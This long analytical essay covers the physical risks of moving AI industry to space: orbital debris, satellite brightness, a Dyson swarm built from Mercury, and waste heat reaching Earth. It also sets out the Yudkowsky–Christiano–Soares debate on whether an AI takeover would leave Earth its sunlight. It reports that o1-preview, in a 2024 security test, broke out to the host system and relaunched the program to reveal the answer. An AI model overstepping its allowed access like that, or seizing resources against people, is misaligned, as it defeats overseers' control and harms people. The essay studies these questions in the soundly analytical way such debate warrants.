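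Disposal is the main open issue. An FCC rule summarised in the Federal Register (2024) requires operators that let satellites fall unsteered from below 2,000 km to complete the disposal within five years of the end of the mission. SpaceX says all its satellites below 600 km will re-enter the atmosphere. For higher ones, it also wanted permission to use storage orbits around Earth or orbits around the Sun, according to iXBT. Either would avoid the pollution from re-entry. But a storage orbit only moves the hazard elsewhere, and reaching an orbit around the Sun from 1,000 km takes about 3 km a second of extra speed, more than ten times the change in speed needed to drop into the atmosphere.

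In support of these alternatives, SpaceX submitted results from high-speed impact tests. It said that the solar panels, which are mostly light, flexible material, should produce very little debris when they break up, and that the worst fragments would come from the dense parts (the body, electronics, batteries and engines). This is plausible, and it matters a great deal because panels would make up so much of each satellite. But the FCC found the evidence insufficient to judge whether the alternative disposal methods meet its rules. It told SpaceX to apply separately before launching any satellite that the company does not plan to bring down through the atmosphere.

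SpaceX has also promised to check new satellites at low altitude before raising them, to carry enough propellant for avoidance and disposal, and to share its satellites' positions about every hour. The low-altitude checks should catch many early faults, and a satellite that fails there will soon fall out of orbit, but the checks can't catch faults that develop later, such as in a satellite's third year at 1,000 km.

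Sunlight gives operators a reason to go higher still. Boley and colleagues find that a satellite on the orbits planned for data centres stays in sunlight all year only above about 1,400 km. Lower down, most satellites pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit for part of the year, and while in shadow they have to run on batteries or pause their work. SpaceX's licence allows orbits only up to 1,002 km, but Blue Origin has applied for orbits up to 1,800 km, where debris would last longer than at any altitude in the Starmind plan.

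### Satellites and the way out

A cascade would mainly damage satellites that stay in the crowded band. The polar-orbiting weather satellites of the United States and Europe, which supply much of the data for forecasts several days ahead, fly at about 820 km, between the lower and upper groups of Starmind satellites. Communication fleets such as Starlink fly lower, but fragments from above would sink through their orbits for centuries. Debris from low orbit would rarely reach navigation satellites such as GPS, at about 20,000 km, or the weather and television satellites that stay above one spot on the equator, near 36,000 km.

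Replacements for those high satellites would still have to cross the debris. Carpineti seems to overstate the danger in repeating a common warning that, in the worst case, spacecraft could no longer pass through. Suppose the band from 686 to 1,002 km held ten million fragments larger than 1 cm, a hundred times the number assumed above. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres that took ten minutes to cross would have about a one in 35,000 chance of being hit. A satellite a tenth that size that stayed for five years would have a slightly better than even chance of being hit. People could still send probes to the planets, but they could hardly keep a space station or an Earth-observing satellite in the band.

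Working satellites restrict movement too. Lawler and Boley (2026) report in *The U.S. just approved a giant space mirror* that even NASA's Moon missions, Artemis I in 2022 and Artemis II in 2026, had short gaps in their launch windows to avoid satellites, including Starlink's. SpaceX rejects Amazon's image of a "wall of satellites" and says it has launched more than 10,000 of its own without significant constraints on timing. It also proposes to arrange Starmind's orbits so that gaps recur regularly, and offers to coordinate with anyone who launches. This may well work, but it depends on the operator's goodwill. Lawler and Boley note that anyone launching into low orbit must already take SpaceX's operations into account or risk a collision, and mention a near miss between a Starlink and a Chinese satellite in December 2025. If AI industry moved to space and left Earth alone, people on Earth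 would need the same cooperation from whoever ran the satellites.

### More satellites than stars

Even without collisions, everyone would see the sky change. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Lower numbers are brighter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest visible stars are near magnitude 7 under a perfect sky and closer to 5 near a town. Boley and colleagues simulated how three of the proposed fleets would look on a winter evening from 30 degrees latitude, about that of Cairo or New Orleans. They simulated the fleet of Cowboy Space, a startup, at 7 p.m. and the other two at 6 p.m.

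| Fleet | Satellites simulated | Visible and brighter than magnitude 5 | Visible and brighter than magnitude 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,198,120 | 98,000 | 5,100 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 7,100 | 280 |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 1,700 | 320 |
| Stars, for comparison | | 500 | 1 or none |

The satellites would form bright bands that sweep across the sky around dusk and dawn. If operators let the orbits spread by ten degrees either way, the bands would widen to cover most of the sky. Within the Arctic and Antarctic Circles, part of the bands would always be above the horizon, so communities in northern Canada could see them at all hours in winter.

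The numbers depend heavily on how much light the satellites reflect. Boley and colleagues treated each one as a dull sphere with a cross-section of 800 square metres, which matched the average brightness of Starlink satellites in 2020 and 2021. They also modelled a SpaceX fleet about a fifth larger than the licence allows, because the totals in SpaceX's updated filing did not add up to a million. SpaceX aims for magnitude 7, which would hide almost all of its satellites from the naked eye. This would require making a magnitude 3 satellite about 40 times fainter, and current satellites still miss the target. SpaceX has also raised the possibility of satellites of 1,500 square metres.

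Some designs are much larger than Starmind's satellites and would be far more conspicuous. Marcy calculates that solar arrays four kilometres across, each generating five gigawatts, would look nearly as wide as the Moon and outshine Venus.

Large telescopes would detect even satellites too faint to see with the naked eye. Hainaut modelled a five-minute exposure at the European Southern Observatory's Paranal site in Chile, more than an hour after the end of twilight. With SpaceX's million satellites in orbit, the average image taken straight up would contain more than eight bright trails, and images of the most crowded parts of the sky would contain more than 20. Hainaut concludes that the total number of satellites from all operators should stay below about 100,000, even if every one meets the magnitude 7 target, so that trails cause no greater losses for telescopes than technical faults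 already do. Companies and governments have proposed more than 1.7 million satellites.

Debris also reflects light, so a cascade would brighten the whole sky. Hainaut cites a 2021 estimate that the debris accompanying large fleets could add about 10% to the natural glow of a dark sky, enough to prevent leading observatories from making their best observations. The satellites also interfere with infrared and radio telescopes by giving off waste heat and stray radio signals, even in Earth's shadow.

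No US agency has set a limit on satellite brightness. The FCC considered SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation sufficient, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The American Astronomical Society had asked for more and regrets that the licence does not formally require coordination.

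### Asteroids from the direction of the Sun

An asteroid that approaches from the direction of the Sun is above the horizon mainly by day, so telescopes on the ground can look for it only in twilight, low in the sky. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 came from that direction without warning. It was about 20 metres across, and the blast injured around 1,500 people.

Twilight is also when satellites interfere most, because they are still in sunlight while the ground below is dark, and the largest number of them shine in the part of the sky nearest the Sun. Hainaut's trail counts are for later in the night, so twilight images would probably have more trails. Searchers find asteroids by looking for a faint dot that moves across several images. A trail can cover the dot in one image or leave marks that software mistakes for an asteroid.

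The loss would be partial, because trails cover only part of each image and astronomers can repeat a search. NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that will look for asteroids much closer to the Sun. It will operate 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, well beyond the satellites. Astronomers have already found most of the asteroids larger than a kilometre that come near Earth, so any lost warnings would mostly be for smaller ones, some of which could still destroy a city.

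### Services, movement and habitability

Crowded orbits would barely affect the sunlight that reaches Earth. A million satellites of 800 square metres each have a combined area of 800 square kilometres, about six millionths of Earth's sunlit disc. If collisions ground a million five-tonne satellites into grains a millimetre across, the grains would block at most about 20 millionths of the sunlight. Sunlight varies by more than 30 times that amount over the sunspot cycle. Falling debris would occasionally hurt someone or damage property, since nobody can steer a dead satellite towards an ocean, but it couldn't make a region uninhabitable.

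The harm is therefore almost entirely to services and freedom of movement, and it could last for centuries at the higher altitudes. People could still die because of poorer storm forecasts or a missed asteroid. Other damage would also be harder to notice. Several of the instruments behind Loeb's figures for Earth's energy balance fly at 824 km, and without such measurements it would be harder to tell whether industry farther out had begun to change that balance by a few tenths of a percent.

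## A swarm built from Mercury and the sunlight Earth would lose

A complete Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit around the Sun would block all of Earth's sunlight unless its operators left an opening, whereas satellites orbiting Earth would block almost none. Under the best-known design, the operators could finish the swarm within a person's working lifetime.

That design comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. They wanted to show that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, and they calculated that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's whole output. The swarm would supply that energy. They call their method exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly achieve, and they don't predict that anyone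 will build the swarm. They assume that machines will be able to do any task without people, including making more machines.

### Half a planet in mirrors

Mercury is close to the Sun and rich in metal, and its gravity is weak enough to make lifting material off it fairly cheap. Armstrong and Sandberg would turn half the planet into mirrors on independent orbits at about Mercury's own distance from the Sun, 57.9 million kilometres. The mirrors would concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which could beam the power to wherever the owners wanted it. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, gives:

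0.5 × 3.30 × 10²³ kg / 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg/m²

This is a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, much thicker than a mirror needs to be. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely structure is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts. In a talk on the same work, Armstrong calls taking planets apart the conservative assumption, compared with the more daring one that new materials would make it unnecessary.

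Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories turn half of the rock into mirrors, which send power back to Mercury for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching a mirror ends up as useful power on Mercury, that a tenth of this power goes into launching, and that each load of rock takes five years to become mirrors in the right orbits. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about nine megajoules.

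With these numbers, each square metre of mirror can launch the rock needed for another in under three days. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,100 watts per square metre, from which a square metre of mirror supplies about 3,000 watts. Launching uses 300 of those, enough to lift a kilogram every eight hours, and a new square metre of mirror takes 7.8 kg of rock. The five-year wait is the main limit on growth, but the swarm still grows more than a hundredfold in each five-year round. Seven or eight rounds take it from one square kilometre to 42 million billion, the area of the whole sphere.

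Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. They add that the exact efficiencies matter little, because exponential growth would dismantle the planet in a few rounds regardless.

### How late the warning comes

The last rock leaves Mercury in year 31, but turning it into mirrors takes another five years, so the swarm reaches full size in year 36. The table estimates what happens to Earth in the meantime. It assumes that the area of the mirrors doubles every eight months, from the first square kilometre to the full sphere. It also assumes that the mirrors are evenly spread, that they don't overlap and that nobody keeps them out of the clear path, the region between the Sun's disc and Earth.

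| Time since the start | Share of Mercury removed | Share of Earth's sunlight lost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.1% | 0.0007% |
| 28 years | 3% | 0.02% |
| 30 years | 27% | 0.14% |
| 31.2 years | all of it | 0.5% |
| 33 years | | 3% |
| 34 years | | 10% |
| 35 years | | 27% |
| 36 years | | 78% |
| 36.2 years | | 100% |

For the first 29 years, Earth's loss of sunlight is smaller than the Sun's natural variation over its eleven-year cycle. By the time Mercury is gone, Earth has lost only about half a percent of its sunlight, enough to cool the surface by roughly 1 °C in the long run. All the material for the remaining 99.5% of the mirrors is then in space. The loss passes 1% late in year 31, and little more than four years later Earth receives no sunlight. Anyone who waited for a measurable change in the climate before objecting would therefore object only after all the raw material had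 left Mercury.

Telescopes would reveal the swarm much earlier than thermometers would. In year 25 the mirrors would block less than a thousandth of a percent of Earth's sunlight, but they would already have about 4,000 times the surface area of Mercury, so astronomers would almost certainly see them. That would give about eleven years of warning, but the figure depends heavily on the five years the factories take to turn rock into mirrors in orbit. If they took only six months, the same growth formula implies that the swarm would be complete in about six years, and Earth's sunlight would fall from 99% of normal to none in less than a year.

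The last rows of the table are probably too simple, because mirrors on independent orbits would sometimes shade one another, as Armstrong and Sandberg accept. If their positions were random, mirrors with the same total area as the sphere would block 63% of the light, and Earth would keep a little over a third. Earth's effective temperature would then be about 199 K, 56 K below today's, leaving aside the infrared that the swarm would send towards Earth. Operators who wanted the rest of the light would have to build more mirrors or arrange them better.

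Heat may also slow the work. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman likes the paper as exploratory engineering but disputes this part, and Armstrong and Sandberg wonder how anyone would cool the planet's core. By a rough calculation, the launchers would have to put some 3 × 10²² watts into lifting rock in the final year. If they also released a tenth as much power as waste heat at the surface, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 5,000 K, nearly as hot as the Sun's, to radiate that heat away. At 1,000 K, which most rock survives, taking the planet apart would need more than a thousand years, unless the rock left red-hot and carried the heat away.

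Earth would then lose about one percent of its sunlight every thirteen years. But the delay applies only to the heavy mirrors. A complete sphere of film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with struts as heavy as the film, would need less than one percent of Mercury's mass. The launchers could lift that much in about a decade without heating the planet's surface above 1,000 K. So dismantling Mercury would probably take longer than the 31-year figure, but dimming the Sun may well take less time. People on Earth couldn't rely on seeing Mercury shrink as a warning, because a foil swarm would leave the planet almost whole.

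### The argument from seventy-seven dollars

Whether any of this happens to a spared Earth depends on whether the builders leave a gap in the swarm for its sunlight. Some people who favour fast AI development argue that the builders would have no reason to block that light, because the solar system is so large that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not need anything of ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, disputes that inference in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He has warned for two decades that such an AI would probably kill everyone.

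Seen from the Sun, Earth covers 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. Leaving a hole in the swarm so that sunlight could reach Earth would therefore reduce the energy the AI collects by the same fraction. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would never miss it; he would have to want to. An AI with no interest in anything on Earth would not leave a hole, because it would collect slightly more energy without one.

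Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could buy the light. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. But the law assumes that both parties go on existing, and it doesn't show that people could do more with a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could. When cars replaced horses, the work of many horses became worth less than the hay they ate.

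The argument also requires that at least one AI would want all the sunlight rather than stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky argues that a company would regard an AI that settled for a small solar panel as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also argues that an AI shaped by training would probably have many goals, at least one of which it could always serve a little better with a little more energy. His example of an AI that doesn't stop at an obstacle is OpenAI's o1-preview, which in a 2024 security test had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model gained access to the system running the test and launched a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the answer.

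This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is still far from wanting all of a star's energy. Commenters on the post also mention AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which gave away points late in games it was sure to win because its goal was to win by any margin. An AI whose goals can be fully achieved might likewise leave sunlight uncollected. Yudkowsky answers that every AI anyone ever built would have to be this easygoing. That is a lot to rely on when several companies and states are competing to build more capable systems.

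### The price of an opening

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is correct for the light that lands on Earth:

(6,371 km / (2 × 149.6 million km))² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

It would also be the size of the hole if the Sun were a point. As one of the commenters who checked the arithmetic noted in passing, it isn't. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches us from every part of its disc. The clear path is therefore shaped like a cone with its tip cut off, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At a distance x from the Sun its radius is:

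r = 696,000 km − (696,000 km − 6,371 km) × x / 149.6 million km

At Mercury's distance this is about 430,000 km, which is farther than the Moon is from Earth. A round opening of that radius takes up 14 millionths of the sphere. That is 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, so the $77 in his Arnault comparison becomes $2.3 million.

Most of the light that goes through such an opening never reaches Earth. It spreads out, and by the time it has travelled as far as Earth it fills a disc more than four million kilometres across, in which Earth is a speck. More collectors, placed further out around the edge of the narrowing path, could catch nearly all of it. The closer they come to Earth, the less light the AI gives up:

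| Distance of the outermost collectors from the Sun | Radius of the clear path there | Share of the Sun's light given up | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.9 million km (Mercury) | 429,000 km | 14 millionths | $2.3 million |
| 108.2 million km (Venus) | 197,000 km | 0.8 millionths | $140,000 |
| 148.6 million km (just short of Earth) | 11,000 km | 1.4 billionths | $230 |
| Earth itself | 6,371 km | 0.45 billionths | $77 |

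Yudkowsky's figure is thus a lower limit on the loss, which an AI could approach only by building more collectors outside the inner swarm. A collector at Venus's distance circles the Sun in 225 days, while the opening follows Earth round once a year. Behind an otherwise complete inner swarm, the outer collector would therefore spend nearly all its time in the dark. An AI might reasonably decide that such collectors weren't worth making and accept the loss of 14 millionths of the Sun's light.

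Doing without 14 millionths of the collecting power from the start would delay the completion of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm by less than an hour, according to the growth formula.

### Keeping the path clear

A solid shell could have a hole that turned with Earth to let sunlight through. A swarm's collectors would keep crossing the path of that sunlight, because at Mercury's distance they would orbit the Sun every 88 days, about four times for each of Earth's years.

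The simplest rule would seem to be a permanent empty band all the way round the swarm, in the plane of Earth's orbit, wide enough for the clear path to travel along it. No collector would ever have to know where Earth was. The band would need to be about 860,000 km wide and would take up 0.74% of the sphere, which is more than 500 times as much as a single opening. (A band only as wide as Earth looks from the Sun would take up just 43 millionths of the sphere, but it would be about 170 times too narrow, again because the Sun isn't a point.)

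Free-flying collectors can't obey this rule. The plane of any orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun's centre, so the plane of a tilted orbit meets the plane of Earth's orbit along a line through that point. A collector on a tilted orbit must therefore cross Earth's plane, and the band, twice on each trip around the Sun. An untilted orbit would keep it in the band all the time.

The operators could instead time the crossings. They could put the collectors about 59 million kilometres from the Sun, slightly further out than Mercury's average distance, where an orbit takes exactly a quarter of a year. The clear path would then cross each ring of collectors at the same two places in the ring every year, and the operators could leave gaps there. The two gaps would take up about 2% of a steeply tilted ring and more of a ring close to Earth's plane. This would leave more of the swarm empty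 than the empty band would, but it is at least possible.

Far less would be lost if each collector turned edge-on to the Sun whenever it entered the clear path. On average, each would do this about once in 30 years, for about four hours, so the loss would again be only 14 millionths. A thin mirror seen edge-on blocks almost nothing, but the heat engines and solar cells would need another way to keep the path clear. Both methods work only while someone keeps steering the collectors.

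Light pressure could still keep the band empty. Sunlight pushes on whatever it strikes, and that push can keep a large, light mirror circling the Sun permanently above or below Earth's plane. The mirror has to be extremely thin. It can weigh at most about 1.5 grams per square metre if it hovers over the Sun's pole, and about 80 grams at the edge of the band, where it needs the least support. Armstrong and Sandberg's half-millimetre sheets weigh 3,920 grams per square metre, too heavy even there. Their iron film, a thousandth of a millimetre thick, weighs about 8 grams without its struts, so it would work near the band but not at high latitudes.

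The builders could therefore leave an opening for Earth without giving up much, but they would have to choose orbits, materials or steering with Earth in mind, from the start and for as long as the swarm exists.

### An AI that cares a little

An AI with no interest at all in Earth would have no reason to pay for the opening in the swarm, whether it cost $77 or $2.3 million out of $170 billion. The amount matters if the AI cares slightly about Earth, and most serious replies to Yudkowsky start from that possibility.

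Several commenters objected to the choice of Arnault, who does give money away. One put his gifts at around $100 million, more than forty times the corrected price of the opening. Another thought the comparison unfair because even a fairly selfish person often lets people keep what they already have, and people would be asking for that rather than a present. Yudkowsky answers that he never meant to deny that Arnault does good. Rich people spend money on what they care about. Arnault "could spend $77 if he wanted to", but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. If the hope is that an AI will care about people, the argument no longer depends on the size of the solar system.

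The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued a year earlier that an AI might care slightly about people, in a comment on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had written that an indifferent AI could kill people without touching them, because life on Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun. Christiano replied that an AI would gain very little from human deaths, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on many things they barely care about, from preserving the environment to respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a faint preference for or against human survival would therefore outweigh the AI's gain in resources. Christiano sees many ways an AI could acquire such a preference, since training produces messy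 minds and people would have played a large part in the AI's history.

The light that lands on Earth is about half a billionth of the Sun's output, which is within Christiano's range. An opening at Mercury's distance would let out 14 millionths, which is 14,000 times the top of that range. An AI that cared just enough to give up a billionth of the Sun's output would not leave such an opening unless it also built the outer collectors. But Christiano was counting everything an AI might eventually own. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes the same point about the reachable universe. The Sun's output is such a small fraction of that total that no correction to the geometry matters. The right total depends on how patient the AI is. When it builds the swarm, the Sun is all it has, and an AI that discounts the future or is racing a rival would compare the loss with what it has now.

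Soares doubts that an AI would care about humans in a way that helped them. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it with human values. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expects that it would then make versions it liked better and not bother with the originals. Another commenter argues that caring a little may not be enough, since an AI willing to spend one dollar on your survival would still let you die if it cost two.

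Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about half, mainly because AIs at war with one another might be unable to risk any delay. He guesses that keeping Earth fit for people would slow an AI's expansion by about a month, and he worries more about pollution from rapid industry on Earth than about the Dyson swarm. The lost hour supports him on that point, since sparing Earth's sunlight would be one of the smallest sacrifices for an AI that began its expansion on Earth.

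Another reply relies on law rather than affection. One commenter expects AIs to develop within existing systems of contracts and property and to respect them out of self-interest, as countries with strong armies mostly trade with weak neighbours rather than invade them. Others answered that once AIs produced everything, they would only need to agree among themselves to stop honouring human claims. They might not even need such an agreement to take Earth's sunlight, because nobody on Earth holds legal title to it.

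### Sending the light back

*What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* suggests that a kind AI could also close the swarm and redirect some of the light to Earth, but using mirrors inside the swarm would save no light compared with leaving an opening. From Mercury's distance the Sun is 1.4 degrees wide, so a flat mirror there would reflect a beam that spreads by the same angle. By the time it reached Earth, the beam would be at least 2.2 million kilometres across, and only about one part in 30,000 of its light would land on the planet. Curving the mirrors wouldn't help, because no arrangement of mirrors can make the Sun look brighter than it is. To give Earth its normal daylight, the mirrors would have to fill the Sun's usual disc in the sky, and the AI would give up as much light as it would through an opening.

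The swarm could avoid this limit by converting sunlight to electricity and beaming the power to lamps near Earth. If a third of the sunlight became delivered power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and the lamps turned half of that into light, full daylight would take about three billionths of the Sun's output. That is close to Yudkowsky's figure, but somebody would have to keep the lamps running, and the operator could dim them or switch them off.

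An AI that cared about people but not about their planet could keep them alive with much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Crops store at most about 1% of the light they receive, so 80,000 gigawatts of light would in principle be enough to grow their food. That is one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth and about two ten-trillionths of what the Sun emits, which is below the bottom of Christiano's range. The AI could provide this light in sealed habitats and leave everything outside them in the dark.

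## A shell of solar panels beyond Earth's orbit, and the heat Earth can take

Solar collectors beyond Earth's orbit can't block the planet's sunlight, so an operator who wanted to spare Earth might build there instead of keeping a path clear for sunlight closer in. But some of the collectors' waste heat would still reach Earth. A large enough swarm, inside or outside Earth's orbit, could overheat the planet even without blocking any sunlight.

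### Peters's solar-panel sphere

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), Ian Marius Peters, who studies solar cells at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, calculated what would happen if solar panels surrounded the Sun. He told pv magazine that he started out of curiosity, after finding nothing on the idea in the scientific literature. He also called a project of this size absurd and comical, at least today.

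In his model, a panel absorbs sunlight, turns part of it into electricity and warms until it radiates the rest away. Semiconductors absorb visible light well but emit little infrared, because infrared photons carry less energy than the band gap, the smallest energy that the material readily absorbs or emits as light. Bare panels would overheat, so Peters adds a black layer that radiates well. With the best band gap, about 1.3 electronvolts, a sphere at Earth's distance would run at around 400 K and convert at most 25% of the sunlight into electricity.

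Closer to the Sun the panels would be hotter. If a complete sphere sheds its heat only through a black outer surface, its temperature is

T = 394 K / √R

where R is its distance from the Sun in AU. This gives 633 K at Mercury's distance and 270 K at 2.13 AU. Solar cells lose efficiency as they warm, and a sphere inside Earth's orbit would also take Earth's light. Peters concludes that only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could both keep its panels cool and let life on Earth continue. (The first half of that argument applies only to solar panels. The heat engines that Armstrong and Sandberg considered for their Mercury swarm could run much hotter.)

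Even beyond Earth's orbit, the sphere would have to be far from complete. A complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, which doesn't give the swarm's distance. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 AU, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt, which would warm Earth by less than 3 K. Its panels would cover 22% of the sphere and convert 4% of the Sun's output to electricity, so they would be about 18% efficient. They would supply 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, about 760 billion times as much power as people use today.

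The panels would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Spread over the shell, the silicon would be a fifth of a millimetre thick, about as thick as the cells in today's panels.

### Why a shell warms a planet inside it

Earth stays cool by radiating heat to a sky that is almost entirely cold, and a shell around the Sun would replace that sky with a warm surface. The shell absorbs the Sun's whole output and can lose it only through its outer face, so it warms until that face emits as much power as the Sun does. The inner face is about as warm, and it radiates too. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, worked out where this inward radiation goes. A little hits the Sun, and the shell eventually absorbs most of the rest. The shell therefore loses almost no energy this way, but the radiation heats a planet inside it from all sides.

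If the shell is black, each square metre of Earth's surface receives 1,361/R² watts of infrared, the same as the sunlight that each square metre of the shell receives. Earth reflects hardly any infrared, so it absorbs nearly all of this in addition to the 238 watts per square metre it absorbs from sunlight.

| Distance of a complete shell | Temperature of the shell | Extra power Earth absorbs | Earth's effective temperature | Warming before feedbacks |
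|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 AU | 375 K | 1,125 W/m² | 394 K | 139 K |
| 1.52 AU (Mars) | 319 K | 586 W/m² | 347 K | 93 K |
| 2.13 AU | 270 K | 300 W/m² | 312 K | 57 K |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 173 K | 50 W/m² | 267 K | 12 K |
| 9.6 AU (Saturn) | 127 K | 15 W/m² | 258 K | 4 K |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 72 K | 1.5 W/m² | 255 K | 0.4 K |

The first row nearly matches Peters's 140 K, so his figure is probably for a complete shell just outside Earth's orbit. A complete shell at 2.13 AU would warm Earth less, but 57 K is still far too much.

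Making the inner face a poor emitter wouldn't help if the shell were complete. A surface that emits little infrared also absorbs little, so radiation would build up inside until it was as intense as in a black shell. Gaps let radiation escape, so a partial sphere would warm Earth much less. Even so, black panels that covered 22% of the sphere at 2.13 AU and radiated equally from both faces would add about 37 watts per square metre and warm Earth by 9 K. To keep the warming below 3 K, the panels would have to send about five-sixths of their heat outwards, which is consistent with Peters's design of grey panels with a black outer layer.

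The 3 K almost certainly leaves out climate feedbacks, since Peters told pv magazine that the equations are all in textbooks and that conservation of energy settles the relevant questions. Without feedbacks, warming the surface by 3 K takes about 10 watts per square metre. With feedbacks, the same 10 watts would eventually warm it by more than 8 °C, based on the central estimate of Forster and colleagues. Peters compares his 3 K with the world's current warming trajectory, but projections of that trajectory include the feedbacks. He accepts that the sphere would require some system for controlling the planet's temperature.

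### Heat from a swarm inside Earth's orbit

Builders would have a strong reason to stay closer to the Sun than 2.13 AU. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) finds that moving machines closer makes them hotter and less efficient, but that the stronger sunlight more than makes up for the loss. Unless the builders have enough material to catch most of the Sun's light, they should go as close as their machines can stand. Covering 22% of the sphere at Mercury's distance would take only 3% of the area needed at 2.13 AU.

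Suppose that a complete swarm at Mercury's distance leaves Earth its full sunlight and radiates its waste heat evenly in all directions. Then as much power flows outwards past Earth as today, but as infrared. Averaged over the globe it comes to 340 watts per square metre, and Earth absorbs up to all of it:

- absorbed power = 238 + 340 = 578 W/m²
- T⁴ = 578 / (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) = 1.02 × 10¹⁰
- T = 318 K

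Earth would receive sunlight through the opening and, in effect, the same amount of energy again as heat from all directions. This would raise its effective temperature by 63 K, and the greenhouse effect would make the ground hotter still. If only the top hundred metres of the ocean absorbed the extra heat, they would warm by about 30 °C in the first year.

The next table also includes smaller swarms and compares them with swarms of evenly spread collectors that leave no opening for Earth.

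| Covering fraction | Absorbed, with full sunlight | Effective temperature | Absorbed, with no opening | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 W/m² | 254.6 K | 238 W/m² | 254.6 K |
| 0.01 | 242 W/m² | 255.5 K | 239 W/m² | 254.9 K |
| 0.1 | 272 W/m² | 263 K | 248 W/m² | 257 K |
| 0.5 | 408 W/m² | 291 K | 289 W/m² | 267 K |
| 1 | 578 W/m² | 318 K | 340 W/m² | 278 K |

A covering fraction of 1% adds 3.4 watts per square metre, more than all human influence on Earth's energy balance from 1750 to 2019. That is about 1 °C of warming before feedbacks and about 3 °C with them (range 1.9 to 6.7 °C). A swarm this sparse, which few people would call a Dyson sphere, would cause this much warming even if its operator kept the clear path empty.

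The right-hand columns show that a swarm taking all of Earth's sunlight would still warm the planet if it radiated its heat evenly, because Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but almost no infrared. Earth would be dark and about 24 K warmer. Life would therefore freeze behind an enclosed Sun, as Nate Soares describes, only if the swarm sent most of its heat away from Earth.

### The ceiling on Earth's own cooling

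A wet planet can't always radiate more heat as it warms, although the formula for effective temperature assumes it can. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) explains why. As the surface warms, water evaporates, and eventually the lower air holds so much vapour that infrared from the ground cannot get through. Only the upper layers still radiate to space. Their temperature depends on how water vapour condenses, so they emit no more when the ground gets hotter. If the planet absorbs more heat than this limit, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated.

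*Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites two estimates of the runaway greenhouse limit, 276 and 293 watts per square metre. Earth now absorbs 238, which leaves a margin of 38 to 55. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated internally by tides, counts internal heat toward this limit in the same way as absorbed starlight. Infrared from a swarm should count in much the same way, though the air would absorb part of it high up, which might weaken the effect at the ground.

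Other studies give the limit as an amount of sunlight. *A One-Dimensional Energy Balance Model Parameterization for the Formation of CO2 Ice* (2025) finds that a planet orbiting a star like the Sun enters a runaway greenhouse at about 20% more sunlight than Earth gets today. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) uses a three-dimensional climate model and puts the threshold at 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, about 10% more than today. If Earth's reflectivity stayed the same, it would absorb only 24 more watts per square metre at that threshold than it does now.

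Earth can absorb another 24 to 55 watts per square meter before a runaway greenhouse effect begins. If Earth still received full sunlight, a swarm inside its orbit that radiated evenly in all directions would reach that limit once it intercepted somewhere between 7% and 16% of the Sun's light. A complete black shell beyond Earth's orbit would cause a runaway at any distance within about 5 AU of the Sun, and possibly out to 7.5 AU.

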